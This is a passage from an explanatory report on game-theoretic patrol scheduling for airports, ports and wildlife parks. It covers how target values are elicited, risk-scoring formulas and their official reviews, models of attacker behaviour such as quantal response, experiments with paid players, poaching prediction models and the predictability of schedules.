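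These effectiveness numbers can determine what the crews do. Suppose a ten-minute pass has an effectiveness of 0.3 and a half-hour search has 0.6. Ignoring travel time, a boat can spend half an hour giving three areas 0.3 each or one area 0.6. If the areas are about equally valuable, three passes look better. But if a pass's true effectiveness is 0.1, the boat would do better to search one area. Duration is easy to measure, but terrorist attacks on ports are so rare that the Coast Guard can't easily check how well duration predicts a capture.

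The developers also reduced the number of questions they had to ask. They assumed that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, so they did not need to elicit separate values for the attacker. An and colleagues call this assumption a first step and write that the Coast Guard has proposed relaxing it. The first version of the model treated every target as a separate stop, so it needed a travel time for each of hundreds of pairs of targets. Grouping nearby targets into nine patrol areas reduced this to 36 pairs at most.

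The questions also helped the Coast Guard. Its staff had to explain why crews performed certain activities and whether those activities were sufficient. As a result, the model went from two levels of protection, covered and not covered, to several, and the Coast Guard developed new patrol tactics.

Users could also check the values by looking at the schedules. One user complained that the program couldn't be random because it kept sending boats to the same area. The developers found that the area's value was about ten times that of the areas boats rarely visited. They explained this to the user and kept the value. If the firm had misjudged the area, a complaint like this might have been the first sign of the mistake.

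### Thousands of flights

The air marshal service had too many flights to value one at a time. In a test on real data, one week had 2,571 eligible flights, which would have required 10,284 payoffs. Instead, Tsai and colleagues had the experts score the attributes of flights, such as the number of passengers, the flight path and the cities at each end. The program takes each flight's attributes from existing databases, finds the matching scores and combines them into payoffs. The test needed 114 entries, and adding more flights would not have increased that number.

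The method divides terrorism risk into three parts, as is common in estimating it. Threat is the likelihood that someone attempts an attack, vulnerability is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. An expert on airport security can then score vulnerability without judging the intentions of terrorist groups.

Scoring attributes instead of individual flights saves work, but it gives all flights with the same attributes the same value. An agency that scores ten departure cities and twenty destinations needs only 30 scores to value 200 routes, but it can't raise the value of just one route in response to a threat. Raising the departure city's score also raises the values of 19 other routes, and raising the destination's score affects nine others. Similarly, if a country's score is too low, every flight there may get too little protection.

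In such cases, IRIS users can edit the payoffs of a single flight, though Jain and colleagues write that this is rarely necessary. Users can also save a full set of inputs as a project, change a copy when a special risk arises, and reload that copy if the risk returns. The saved projects give the service a record of the values used for each schedule.

### Four flights and two tours

The modellers have to decide what counts as a target before anyone can value the targets. An air marshal flies a tour of several flights that ends at home. The IRIS developers considered treating each tour as a target and adding up the values of its flights, but they rejected this approach.

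Tsai and colleagues explain why with four flights. A and B have medium value, C has a very high value and D a very low one. The only possible tours are A with B and C with D. If the two tours have the same total value, the program will cover them equally, even though the attacker doesn't have to fly a tour and can just attack C.

For example, suppose the attacker gains 5 from an uncovered A or B, 9 from C and 1 from D, and nothing if a marshal is aboard. The A and B tour and the C and D tour are each worth 10, so a program that uses tour values puts its one marshal on each tour half the time. The attacker then expects 4.5 from C and only 2.5 from A or B. If the program treats the flights as separate targets, it puts the marshal on the C and D tour about 64% of the time. The attacker then expects about 3.2 from A, B or C, so the expected loss falls by more than a quarter with the same marshal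 and flight values.

IRIS keeps one list of the flights an attacker can choose and another of the tours a marshal can fly. PROTECT makes the same distinction. Its boats visit patrol areas, but its attacker picks a single target within an area.

### One method for 400 airports

GUARDS was meant for more than 400 airports, too many for its developers to meet with the staff of each one. TSA headquarters couldn't supply all the values either, because airports differ too much. But it wanted a common standard of security, so each airport couldn't simply value its areas however it liked.

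Pita, Tambe and colleagues describe a two-phase compromise in *GUARDS*. Headquarters first defined the kinds of area in an airport, the standard security activities and what staff could do. It also decided what each airport could change, and kept that list short to avoid overwhelming local users. Each airport then entered its own areas, the activities available in each area and the number of staff on each day. It could also add activities that weren't on the standard list.

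Local users did not choose the value of an area directly. For each area, they answered a fixed set of questions, such as how many people an attack might kill and whether the area had access control. A formula then turned the answers into payoffs for both the TSA and the attacker. An airport could therefore change the facts about an area but not the importance of each fact. (GUARDS also models attackers who plan around particular security activities, which adds a cost of evasion to the inputs.)

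The developers had a good reason to ask for facts rather than ratings. Pita and colleagues warn that security staff asked to rate a successful attack on a ten-point scale may give every area −10 for themselves and 10 for the attacker. Those ratings are understandable, since any attack on an airport would be terrible. But if all the areas have the same payoffs, the program will spread staff evenly, producing a uniform random schedule that the agency could have made without any ratings.

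Factual questions make this less likely, but they still leave room for judgement. The number of deaths in a ticket hall depends on the size of the bomb and the time of day, so two airports with identical halls could give different answers unless headquarters also specifies the attack. The developers also advise showing users how their answers affect the schedule.

### How the formula changes the ranking

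IRIS and GUARDS both need a formula to combine several scores into one value, and the choice of formula can determine which targets get the most protection. For example, a hypothetical flight X might score 0.8 for threat, 0.2 for vulnerability and 0.5 for consequence, while flight Y scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. Adding the scores ranks X higher (1.5 to 1.4), but multiplying them ranks Y higher (0.09 to 0.08).

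| Rule | Flight X | Flight Y | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the three scores | 0.08 | 0.09 | Y |
| Add the three scores | 1.5 | 1.4 | X |
| Add, counting consequence twice | 2.0 | 2.0 | Tie |
| 20% threat, 80% consequence | 0.56 | 0.54 | X |
| 10% threat, 90% consequence | 0.53 | 0.57 | Y |

Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence gives the expected harm if threat and vulnerability are probabilities and consequence is an amount of harm. If all three are only ratings between 0 and 1, their product isn't an expected harm. Adding them can give odd results, since a flight with the highest possible threat and consequence but no vulnerability would score 2 out of 3, even though an attack on it could never succeed.

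Multiplying probability by deaths involves a value judgement, even when the probabilities are perfect. A 90% chance of 10 deaths and a 0.9% chance of 1,000 deaths both come to 9 expected deaths. An agency might think it much more important to prevent the larger attack, and if so it should not simply multiply. Experts on aviation or explosives can estimate the probabilities and the deaths, but they have no special authority to decide how much worse the larger attack is.

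The last two rows of the table use weights from a grant program. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gives states and cities money for security, and some of its programs rank applicants by risk. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found that FEMA usually gave threat a weight of 20% and consequence 80%. FEMA changed the weights to 10% and 90% for some programs that also prepare for natural disasters, so that terrorism would count for less. It set vulnerability to 1 for every applicant, partly because it didn't have the staff to assess them all.

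Population was the largest part of the consequence score, so the council concluded that the formula roughly ranked places by population. FEMA staff said the recipients found this acceptable. Ranking by population may be a sensible way to share out grants, but the council wanted FEMA to be explicit that population largely determined the results.

Some of these criteria are still unclear to applicants. WorkBoat's *FEMA should improve transparency of grant decisions GAO report says* covers port security grants from 2018 to 2024, which totalled $690 million. The grant announcements did not describe all the criteria that FEMA and the Coast Guard used to evaluate applications.

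### Official reviews of risk scores

Outsiders can't check the formulas in ARMOR, IRIS or GUARDS because the agencies keep them secret. The best public evidence on this kind of scoring comes from reviews of similar models, the closest of which is the Coast Guard's Maritime Security Risk Analysis Model (MSRAM). It scores targets in ports across the country by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. It's unclear whether the firm that valued Boston's targets for PROTECT drew on MSRAM.

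MSRAM replaced a cruder tool that the Coast Guard introduced after the September 2001 attacks. USCG Proceedings, a Coast Guard journal, notes that the old tool relied so much on local judgement that it was hard to draw national conclusions from the results. The new model covered more than 28,000 targets by the time of GAO's *Coast Guard* (2011), an audit of the model and its use. Intelligence staff supply threat scores for the whole country, while port security specialists in each of 35 regional sectors score vulnerability and consequence.

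To compare different kinds of harm, MSRAM converts them into points, each representing a loss of $1 million to the American public. It values a life at $6.3 million, a figure taken from published research, so an attack that kills ten people scores 63 points, the same as one that causes $63 million of damage. Specialists also have to score damage to national security and the loss of a symbol, for which published research gives no obvious dollar value. The National Research Council noted that the Department of Homeland Security had gradually dropped national icons from its infrastructure analyses, apparently because it was unclear how to measure their importance.

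The Coast Guard worked hard to make the scores consistent. It gave specialists a calculator for the effects of explosions and a suggested range for each score. Each year, reviewers look for scores more than two standard deviations from the national average for the same kind of target and attack. Local staff must change these scores or justify them, and headquarters usually accepts the justification. Officials in one sector, for instance, defended high scores at a small port because their state depended on it for energy imports.

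This review should catch typing errors and wild guesses, but it can't show that the average is right. Officials in 20 of the 35 sectors told GAO that assessing consequences was difficult and often subjective, even with the tools. They found economic effects especially hard to assess, since few port specialists know how quickly an industry can recover. In 19 sectors, officials said they lacked the time to do the yearly assessments properly.

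GAO concluded that MSRAM generally met the department's standards for a risk assessment. It mainly criticized the Coast Guard for not documenting the uncertainty in the scores, which left commanders unable to tell how easily the ranking might change. In the flight example, raising X's vulnerability from 0.2 to 0.23 increases its product to 0.092 and puts it ahead of Y, and few experts could claim to know a vulnerability that precisely. The Coast Guard agreed to improve the documentation and make the model available for outside review.

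The National Research Council was much harsher about the department's methods in general, although it did not review MSRAM in detail. Apart from the models for natural disasters, it found none that were yet adequate for decisions, because nobody had tested whether they were valid and reliable. It gave an example with made-up data for central Chicago, in which a vulnerability index rose from 52.48 to 68.78 after security improvements, and the analysts presented this as a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability. The council pointed out that an error of 20% in each number could reverse their order.

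The council also objected to the multiplication itself, calling it "not an adequate calculation tool for estimating risk in the terrorism domain". Unlike a flood, a terrorist may look for the weakest target, so threat depends on vulnerability and consequence, and it changes when the defender moves its patrols. GAO noted the same limitation in MSRAM, and Coast Guard officials said they were developing another model that might address it.

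A security game partly addresses this objection because it recalculates the attacker's choice for every possible coverage plan. But the payoffs can reintroduce the problem if a flight's value to the defender already includes the likelihood of an attack. The program then counts that likelihood twice, in the payoff and in its prediction of the attacker's choice.

MSRAM's vulnerability score can cause a similar error because it includes the chance that existing security, including the Coast Guard's own, will stop an attack. Suppose an attack on a pier would cause 100 points of harm and would succeed 60% of the time without patrols, but only 30% of the time with the current ones. The expected loss from an attack on the unpatrolled pier is 60 points. If an analyst enters 30 instead, the pier's value is halved because boats already protect it, and the program may send those boats elsewhere. MSRAM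 can also report a target's risk without the Coast Guard's contribution, and a patrol program would need that figure.

### A procedure for eliciting values

An agency starting from scratch could avoid most of these problems with the following steps.

1. **List the targets and the patrols separately.** Each target should be something that an attacker could choose, such as a flight or a pier. A patrol can cover several targets.
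2. **Specify the attack.** Give everyone the same scenario, such as a truck bomb at the busiest hour, so that differences in their estimates reflect differences between the targets.
3. **Ask for quantities that experts can estimate.** These include deaths, repair costs and the chance of success with no patrol present. Ask for a low, a likely and a high figure, and record any disagreement between experts.
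4. **Have a senior official approve the value judgements.** The official should decide how to compare deaths with money, how much weight to give very large attacks, and how to combine the scores. Keep a written record of the reasons, even if it has to be secret.
5. **Compare pairs of targets.** Show the experts some pairs that the formula ranks closely or in a surprising order. If they disagree with the ranking, find out whether an estimate or the formula is wrong before changing either.
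6. **Run the program with the low and high figures.** Show the experts the resulting schedules as well as the values. Spend any remaining time on the estimates that change the coverage most. Methods based on regret, the loss from planning with the wrong values, can help choose the next question.
7. **Put a date on every value.** Passenger numbers need regular updates, and a payoff that someone raised because of an intelligence report should return to normal on a set date unless someone renews it.

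## Describing the adversary's aims and behaviour

The experts' values specify how bad each attack would be, but not which attack to expect. Suppose the patrol in the two-target example divides its time equally. The defender then loses 3 on average if the attacker chooses A, and 1.5 if the attacker chooses B. The software can't evaluate this schedule without a description of how the attacker chooses.

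In general, the defender's expected payoff is

q₁ · D₁ + q₂ · D₂ + …

where D is the defender's expected payoff if the attacker strikes a given target under the schedule, and q is the chance that the attacker picks that target. An agency can estimate the D values from its own losses and patrols. The q values depend on what the attacker wants and how carefully the attacker chooses, and the agency usually has to guess both.

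### One set of payoffs or two

The simplest assumption about the attacker's aims is that the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, which game theorists call a zero-sum game. The Coast Guard's PROTECT program used this assumption to reduce elicitation, although Shieh, An and colleagues (2012) acknowledge in *PROTECT* that security games are generally not zero-sum.

The zero-sum assumption also protects the defender, perhaps unintentionally, against attackers who don't behave as predicted. With the 60/40 split in the two-target example, the defender loses 2 whichever target the attacker picks, so it makes no difference whether the attacker misjudges the payoffs, has a private grudge against the owners of B or tosses a coin. In any zero-sum game, the best plan against a perfectly rational attacker is also the plan with the best worst case, known as the maximin plan. An attacker who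 departs from the predicted choice therefore can't do more damage than the model predicts. Shieh and colleagues saw this in simulations of Boston, where the defender did better on average when they added random errors to the attacker's payoffs but not the defender's.

A model with separate payoffs for the attacker and defender loses that guarantee. ARMOR, the Los Angeles airport program, used separate payoffs partly because a captured attacker might still enjoy the publicity. Suppose publicity makes capture at A worth 3 to the attacker instead of −2, and the defender's payoffs stay the same. If the patrol spends a share *c* of its time at A, the attacker's expected payoff there is now 8 − 5*c*, and A and B become equally attractive at *c* = 90%. Under the tie-breaking rule, the attacker chooses A, where the patrol will probably be waiting, so the defender's expected gain in the model is 1.

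If the agency is wrong that the attacker cares about publicity, the attacker will go to B and the defender will lose 3.5. The 60/40 plan would have lost 2 either way. Separate payoffs can therefore make better use of a patrol when the agency has sound knowledge of the attacker, but they can do real harm when it relies on mistaken assumptions.

A zero-sum model ignores even good intelligence about what attackers want. If the Coast Guard knew that no terrorist group had any interest in a grain terminal, a zero-sum program would still guard the terminal according to the damage an attack would do. This limitation seems acceptable in Boston, where there was little evidence about what an attacker would want.

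### Several types of attacker

An agency that can't settle on one description of the attacker can enter several, called types, and give each a probability. The types in ARMOR differ in their money, skills and planning constraints. Pita and colleagues write that the airport police considered four types the minimum for scheduling dog patrols, but the actual number is secret.

Types are especially useful when some attackers are easier to deter than others. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the attacker in the two-target example is the original one and an 80% chance that it is an amateur who is more afraid of capture. The amateur also gets 8 from A or 4 from B if the target is uncovered, but gets −12 at A or −8 at B if the patrol is there, and can stay at home for a payoff of 0. Under the 60/40 split, the amateur expects −4 from A and −0.8 from B, so it stays at home. The defender's expected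 loss falls from 2 to 0.4 with the same schedule.

Pita and colleagues found a similar effect in a test with two attacker types. Both types attacked when there was one checkpoint, but when there were two, one type gave up, and against that type alone ARMOR's schedule did no better than choosing roads uniformly at random. This would matter to a commander deciding whether to pay for another checkpoint, but a model with a single determined attacker would not show it.

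The probabilities are hard to justify, because no airport has had enough attacks to estimate what share came from each type. How much an error in them matters depends on the game. A list of types also covers only the attackers that someone thought of. ARMOR still assumes that each type calculates perfectly, so adding types accounts for uncertainty about what the attacker wants but not about whether the attacker will make a mistake.

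### Attackers who make mistakes

Quantal response is a model of an attacker who usually picks a good target but sometimes picks a worse one, and who makes small mistakes more often than large ones. The chance of an attack on target *i* is proportional to exp(λ·Uᵢ), where Uᵢ is the attacker's expected payoff there. To turn these into probabilities, the program divides each by their sum:

qᵢ = exp(λ·Uᵢ) / [exp(λ·U₁) + exp(λ·U₂) + …]

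The parameter λ sets how closely the attacker's choices follow the payoffs. At λ = 0 the attacker is equally likely to choose any target, and as λ grows the attacker's behaviour approaches perfect rationality.

With the patrol split 50/50, the attacker expects 3 at A and 1.5 at B. For λ = 1.5, exp(4.5) is about 90 and exp(2.25) is about 9.5, so the chance of an attack on A is 90 / 99.5, or 0.90.

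| λ | Chance of attacking A | Chance of attacking B | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 2.52 |
| 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.86 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 3.00 |

The attacker's choice probabilities depend only on the product of λ and the difference in payoffs. If the agency multiplied every payoff by ten, an attacker with λ = 0.5 would choose A more than 99.9% of the time. A value of λ is therefore meaningful only for a given payoff scale, and an agency that rescales its payoffs has to rescale λ as well.

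In the two-target example, replacing a perfectly rational attacker with a quantal one makes little difference to the best plan. At λ = 1.5, the best split is about 61.5% at A, which reduces the expected loss from 2 to 1.98. If the attacker were perfectly rational, the expected loss with that split would be 2.08. There is little to gain because the game is zero-sum and the 60/40 plan already limits the expected loss to 2 against any attacker.

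When the two sides have separate payoffs, the difference can be large. In the earlier tie-breaking example from Tambe and colleagues, 50/50 coverage gave the defender 5 if the indifferent attacker chose the first target and −5 if the attacker chose the second. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes the attacker chooses the first. A quantal attacker chooses each target half the time, so the defender's expected payoff is 0.

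The usual remedy, shifting one percentage point of coverage, should give the defender 4.9. But an attacker with λ = 1.5 hardly notices such a small difference and still picks the second target 48.5% of the time, so the defender can expect only 0.15. The best plan against this attacker covers the first target 28% of the time, which makes that target clearly more attractive. The defender can then expect about 1.6.

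Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, found that ties cause the same problem in a much larger game. They studied a defender who places decoys on a computer network to trap intruders, and tested plans against simulated attackers in 144 scenarios where the defender's model of the attacker was wrong. Plans made for a quantal attacker beat plans made for a perfect one in every scenario, by 46% to 175%. The gain came mostly from ties, not from spreading the decoys over more machines as the researchers had expected, because networks contain many near-identical machines that look equally good to an intruder but would harm the defender to different degrees if attacked. In one version of the game, the equilibrium plan left nine targets tied, and its predicted payoff for the defender was about 17 points too high.

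In the games studied, the most damaging attacker was moderately confused, with λ at about 0.5. This can't happen in a zero-sum game, where no attacker does more harm to a well-prepared defender than a perfectly rational one.

These results come from simulated attackers who mostly make the kinds of error that a quantal plan allows for. They are good evidence that an agency shouldn't rely on attackers breaking ties in its favour, but they don't show that real intruders follow the quantal formula.

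### How PROTECT chose a value for λ

PROTECT was the first fielded security program to use quantal response. Its developers had no record of attacks on Boston's port from which to estimate λ, so they set it in three steps.

The first step was to rule out the extremes, because an attacker who picks targets at random (λ = 0) and one who never errs (λ = ∞) both seemed implausible to the Coast Guard's experts.

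The developers then looked for a plausible range for λ. With Boston's payoffs, an attacker with λ = 4 would nearly always choose the same target, and one with λ = 0.5 would choose almost at random. Experts on terrorist behaviour advised using a broad range, so the developers used everything from 0.5 to 4.

Finally, they computed the best plan for a series of λ values and tested each plan against attackers from the whole range, treating every value in it as equally likely. The plan for λ = 1.5 had the highest average payoff.

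The last step is a sensible way to choose one number from a range, but the result depends on the weights. An expert who believed that terrorists plan carefully would give more weight to values near 4 and probably get a λ above 1.5. A good average can also include a bad result against one kind of attacker. Shieh and colleagues call the choice of λ "a complex issue" and leave it for future work.

In simulations with Boston's payoffs, the plan for λ = 1.5 did better than the plan for a perfect attacker even when the attacker's true λ was different, across the range that the Coast Guard considered plausible. Its advantage grew when boats covered targets more or less often than planned. The plan for a perfect attacker leaves several targets tied as the worst for the defender, so a missed patrol is likely to expose one of them, whereas the plan for λ = 1.5 usually leaves only one such target.

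Every attacker in the Boston simulations followed the quantal formula, so the simulations could support the choice of 1.5 only on the assumption that the formula was right. Evidence for the formula itself had to come from people.

### Experiments with paid players

The main evidence came from an online game modelled on the Los Angeles airport and its eight terminals. Players saw eight gates and knew that three were guarded, but not which three. For each gate, the screen showed the chance that it was guarded, the reward for opening it if it was unguarded and the penalty if it was guarded. For example, one gate had a 59% chance of a guard, a reward of 8 and a penalty of 3, so opening it was worth about 1.5 points on average.

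In the experiment that An and colleagues report, players started with $8, won or lost 10 cents a point and took home about $14 on average. For each of seven sets of payoffs, the researchers computed the guards' probabilities in five ways and recorded 40 players' choices against each. They then compared the defender's average payoffs.

| Rival strategy | What it assumes about the attacker | Sets in which quantal response did better | Statistically significant |
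|---|---|---|---|
| DOBSS | Perfect rationality | 7 of 7 | 5 |
| COBRA | Near-best choices and some misreading of probabilities | 7 of 7 | 3, and a fourth borderline |
| BRPT | Prospect theory | 7 of 7 | 7 |
| RPT | Prospect theory with some errors | 3 of 7, with the rest similar | 3 |

ARMOR uses the DOBSS method. Prospect theory holds that people judging risks overweight small probabilities and feel losses more than gains. The basic model built on prospect theory performed poorly, which surprised the researchers. It still predicts that every attacker will choose the same target, so it leaves the defender exposed to any attacker who chooses a different one.

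*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) reports a larger version with players from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Between 80 and 91 people played each game. The quantal response model did significantly better than the perfect rationality model in six of the seven sets.

In this study, an average of 67% of players did not choose the target that a perfectly rational attacker would. Quantal response was no better than a model of perfect rationality at predicting the most popular target, because both rank the targets in the same order. Its advantage came from predicting much more accurately how the other players would spread out, which a defender needs to know to decide how much to guard the second and third choices.

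Some of those other choices led to large losses for the defender. In one set of payoffs, one gate offered the player a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10. COBRA treated it as a choice nobody would make and guarded it at most 5% of the time. About 10% of players chose it anyway, and the defender lost 6 on each unguarded visit. The players may have liked the low chance of a guard. When Yang and colleagues changed the quantal response model to give extra weight to the least guarded gate, the defender did significantly better in two of four new payoff sets. In both, the defender stood to lose a lot at the gate that ordinary quantal response guarded least.

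The benefit will probably be smaller in the field, for two reasons. First, the researchers chose four of their seven sets of payoffs to help tell the models apart. They generated 1,000 random sets, discarded about three-quarters because the rival strategies were too similar, and drew the four from the remainder. Second, the strategies' results were closer together on the other three sets, which came from an earlier experiment.

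More importantly for PROTECT, none of the seven sets was zero-sum. Yang and colleagues left out a zero-sum set from the earlier experiment, partly because DOBSS, COBRA and the maximin plan are identical in such a game. The experiments therefore tested quantal response where it is most useful, but the Coast Guard then used it in a zero-sum game, where the standard plan already protects the defender against the attacker's mistakes. The laboratory results support the idea that people choose in roughly this way, but they don't measure how much using it helped in Boston.

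The maximin plan did worse on average than the quantal response plan in all seven sets. But it generally had the best worst case, and its results varied least from one player to another. An agency that faces thousands of small offences should care about the average, but one that expects a single attack in twenty years might reasonably prefer the maximin plan.

### From players to terrorists

Players in the Mechanical Turk study spent an average of 28 minutes on 40 games and earned a bonus of about $1.45. A terrorist cell may spend months on one decision, argue about it and rehearse. Its choices should therefore be more consistent than the players', and its λ higher.

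On the other hand, the players were shown exact probabilities and payoffs, whereas a terrorist has to estimate the patrols by watching them and may be badly wrong. An attacker who calculates perfectly from bad information can look to the defender much like one who calculates badly, which would mean a lower λ.

Yang and colleagues estimated λ at 0.55 from one group of players and 0.76 from another, on a payoff scale similar to PROTECT's. In the two-target example with a 50/50 split, these values give a 70% or 76% chance of an attack on A, compared with 90% at PROTECT's 1.5. The Coast Guard in effect assumed that terrorists choose more carefully than people playing for cents. That is plausible, but no experiment supports 1.5 over 1 or 3.

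The experiments make it hard to defend the assumption that people are perfectly rational. If two-thirds of players miss the best target when they have every number on the screen, an agency shouldn't rely heavily on attackers finding it in a real port. Yang and colleagues accept that real adversaries are a different population. They suggest that an agency could start with a λ close to perfect rationality and adjust it as evidence arrives, but in counterterrorism there may never be enough evidence to do so.

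An agency can also do without a value for λ by using MATCH, a method that limits the damage when an attacker doesn't choose its best target, whatever the reason. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) explains that MATCH limits the defender's extra loss to β times what the attacker gives up by choosing a worse target. With β = 2, an attacker who chooses a target worth 1 less can increase the defender's loss by at most 2. The agency still has to choose β, but it can do so by deciding how much risk it will accept. Rahman and colleagues note that MATCH can outperform quantal response when the estimate of λ is poor.

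### Learning from poachers

Wildlife rangers can learn more about their adversaries than counterterrorism agencies can. Poachers strike often, so parks have years of attack records. Poachers also spend less time on each attack and do less surveillance than terrorists, so it is less realistic to treat them as perfect planners.

The first models of poachers adapted quantal response. One version, subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), replaces the attacker's expected payoff with a weighted sum:

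w₁ · coverage + w₂ · reward + w₃ · penalty

The program estimates the weights from past choices, so nobody has to guess how much attackers care about each factor, but the estimates can be misleading. De Nittis and Trovò report that when researchers fitted the model to laboratory players, the weight on coverage came out positive in every experiment, as if patrols attracted attackers. A defender who trusted that weight might have concluded that guarding a target made it less safe. In fact, the players avoided heavily guarded targets and chose ones with moderate to very low coverage, a pattern that a single weight can't express. The researchers fixed this with a curve that allows attackers to respond differently to low and high coverage.

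A further problem in real parks is that rangers record only the poaching they find. Snares are small and well hidden, and there are no records for places rangers don't visit. To account for this, a model called CAPTURE used one layer to estimate the chance that poachers attack each square kilometre and another to estimate the chance that rangers notice an attack.

Kar, Ford and colleagues describe in *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* the problems they had using CAPTURE in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park. The model sometimes predicted near-certain attacks on 80% of the park. Patrol records can only test its attack and detection layers together, because a park with many attacks and poor detection produces the same records as one with few attacks and good detection. A trained model could therefore match the rangers' findings fairly well even if its map of attacks was useless. CAPTURE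 also took about six hours to run, and neither rangers nor local experts could easily interpret its weights.

The same researchers then built INTERCEPT, which drops quantal response. It is a set of five decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about a square's features, such as its animal density, its distance from a road and how much rangers patrol it. If at least three trees predict an attack, INTERCEPT predicts one too. Some trees also include a question about whether a square is next to several others with predicted attacks, because poaching tends to cluster. An expert can read the rules and object to any that look wrong.

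The researchers trained the models on records from 2003 onwards and tested them on records from 2014 and then 2015. In the table, precision is the share of flagged squares where rangers had found poaching, and recall is the share of squares with known poaching that the model flagged.

| Test year | Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Flag every square | 3% | 100% |
| 2014 | CAPTURE | 25% | 39% |
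| 2014 | INTERCEPT | 37% | 45% |
| 2015 | Flag every square | 7% | 100% |
| 2015 | CAPTURE | 13% | 63% |
| 2015 | INTERCEPT | 63% | 41% |

INTERCEPT's large lead in 2015 matters to a park with few rangers, who can't check a long list of false alarms. The absolute scores are probably too high. Kar and colleagues compared 193 variants of 41 models on these two years, and the best of so many will have scored well partly by luck. They also removed about 10% of the test data, where squares with the same features and patrol levels had different outcomes in training and testing. But some of the low precision may be due to snares that rangers missed.

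The move to classifiers also changed the model's purpose. Quantal response predicts how attackers will react to any schedule, even an untried one, so a program can use it to search for the best schedule. A classifier learns where rangers found poaching on the patrols they actually made. If rangers have always gone where they expected snares, the records will show more poaching in heavily patrolled squares, and a classifier may learn to treat patrols as a sign of poaching. That is fine for a forecast, but a program that used the same model to choose patrols could keep rangers away in order to lower the predicted poaching.

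### Newer poaching models

Recent models try to predict how poachers will react to patrols as well as where they will be. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) uses a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators, to produce a range of possible poaching patterns for a given set of patrols. The model forecast real poaching data with smaller errors than earlier methods.

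Some of the same researchers then built WILDFLOW, which predicts the poaching risk in each square kilometre for each month. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of it on records from Queen Elizabeth and from Murchison Falls, a larger Ugandan park. WILDFLOW starts with a simple linear model's forecast. A neural network then adjusts the whole map, taking account of neighbouring squares and the previous month's patrols. Neighbouring squares matter because poachers who avoid a patrolled square may move to one next to it.

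Like CAPTURE, WILDFLOW separates poaching from its detection. Suppose a square has a 50% chance of containing snares, and a visit finds them 30% of the time if they are there. Two visits would miss them with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If both visits find nothing, the chance that the square has snares is

0.5 × 0.49 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.49) ≈ 0.33

A model that recorded the square as free of poaching would be wrong a third of the time. When Kong and colleagues removed the detection part from WILDFLOW, its accuracy at Murchison Falls fell in all five test years.

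They measured accuracy with the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between false alarms and missed poaching. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores roughly the share of cases with recorded poaching.

| Model | Murchison Falls, 2017–2021 | Queen Elizabeth, 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| WILDFLOW | 0.411 | 0.205 |
| Graph neural network | 0.384 | 0.162 |
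| Logistic regression | 0.367 | 0.186 |
| Diffusion model | 0.347 | 0.155 |
| Transformer | 0.343 | 0.164 |

WILDFLOW has the best average score in both parks, but by a modest margin. Its score at Murchison Falls varied by about 0.1 from year to year, several times its lead over the next model. Logistic regression, a statistical method that runs in seconds on a laptop, outscored the transformer and the diffusion model in both parks. The researchers attribute this to small, noisy datasets. They train on only the previous three years because staffing and the prices of wildlife products change, and they can't simply pool data from parks that differ so much. The diffusion model may have done worse here than in the earlier study because it had to learn from many more features of the landscape.

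Nobody can observe the true amount of poaching, so these scores measure how well a model predicts what rangers found on past patrols. Kong and colleagues plan pilots in Murchison Falls and in Nigeria's Cross River National Park to see whether the forecasts help on new patrols. Until then, a park with little computing power could use logistic regression, which is only slightly less accurate and would give staff results that are much easier to check.

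## Setting how unpredictable the patrols should be

The payoffs and the attacker model determine how often a patrol should be at each target, but not the order in which it should visit them. In the basic game, the defender's score depends only on these coverage probabilities, so two schedules with the same coverage get the same score even if an attacker could predict one of them perfectly.

### Patterns and misplaced patrols

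In the two-target example, the best plan puts the patrol at A 60% of the time. A supervisor could do this by repeating A, A, B, A, B. An attacker who knows only the 60/40 split expects to gain 2, as the model predicts. But an attacker who watches for a couple of weeks can work out the cycle, wait for a day when the patrol is at B, and strike A for a gain of 8.

A schedule with no pattern can also fail. If the supervisor tosses a coin each morning to place the patrol, nobody can predict its location correctly more than half the time. But the patrol is at A too rarely, and an attacker who strikes there gains 3 on average.

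Predictability is how accurately an observer can forecast where the patrols will be. Exploitability is how much worse the defender does when an attacker uses what they learn from watching the patrols. The table compares the three schedules.

| Schedule | Days an observer can forecast | Attacker's best expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat A, A, B, A, B | 100% | 8 |
| Random, 50% at A | 50% | 3 |
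| Random, 60% at A | 60% | 2 |

The best schedule is more predictable than the coin toss. An observer who guesses A every day will be right 60% of the time, but this helps them little because it only confirms that the more valuable target is usually guarded.

A small increase in predictability can also do a lot of harm, as the no-repeat habit at Los Angeles airport before ARMOR shows. Suppose there are five equally valuable roads and one checkpoint, and each day the police choose at random among the four roads they didn't use the day before. An observer can correctly guess the checkpoint's location 25% of the time, compared with 20% if the police chose among all five. But the chance of meeting a checkpoint on the previous day's road falls from 20% to zero.

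Jain and colleagues simulated this weakness with one checkpoint, five roads and random target values between 1 and 10. They compared ARMOR's schedule with a fixed rotation and with a random schedule that never repeated a road on consecutive days. The simulated attacker watched for up to 100 days, recorded the checkpoints and used confidence intervals to look for recurring sequences. Over 100 trials, ARMOR's schedule gave the defender the highest average payoff, because the attacker could exploit the other two with simple pattern recognition.

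The simulation doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing patterns, because ARMOR also gave more time to the valuable roads, while the rotation and the no-repeat schedule visited every road equally often. To separate the two effects, the simulation would have needed a fourth schedule that used ARMOR's coverage in a fixed cycle.

### What equal coverage costs

Jain and colleagues also measured how much a defender loses by ignoring target values when the patrols have no pattern to find. They compared ARMOR's plans with uniform random ones in four of the games it used for dog patrols.

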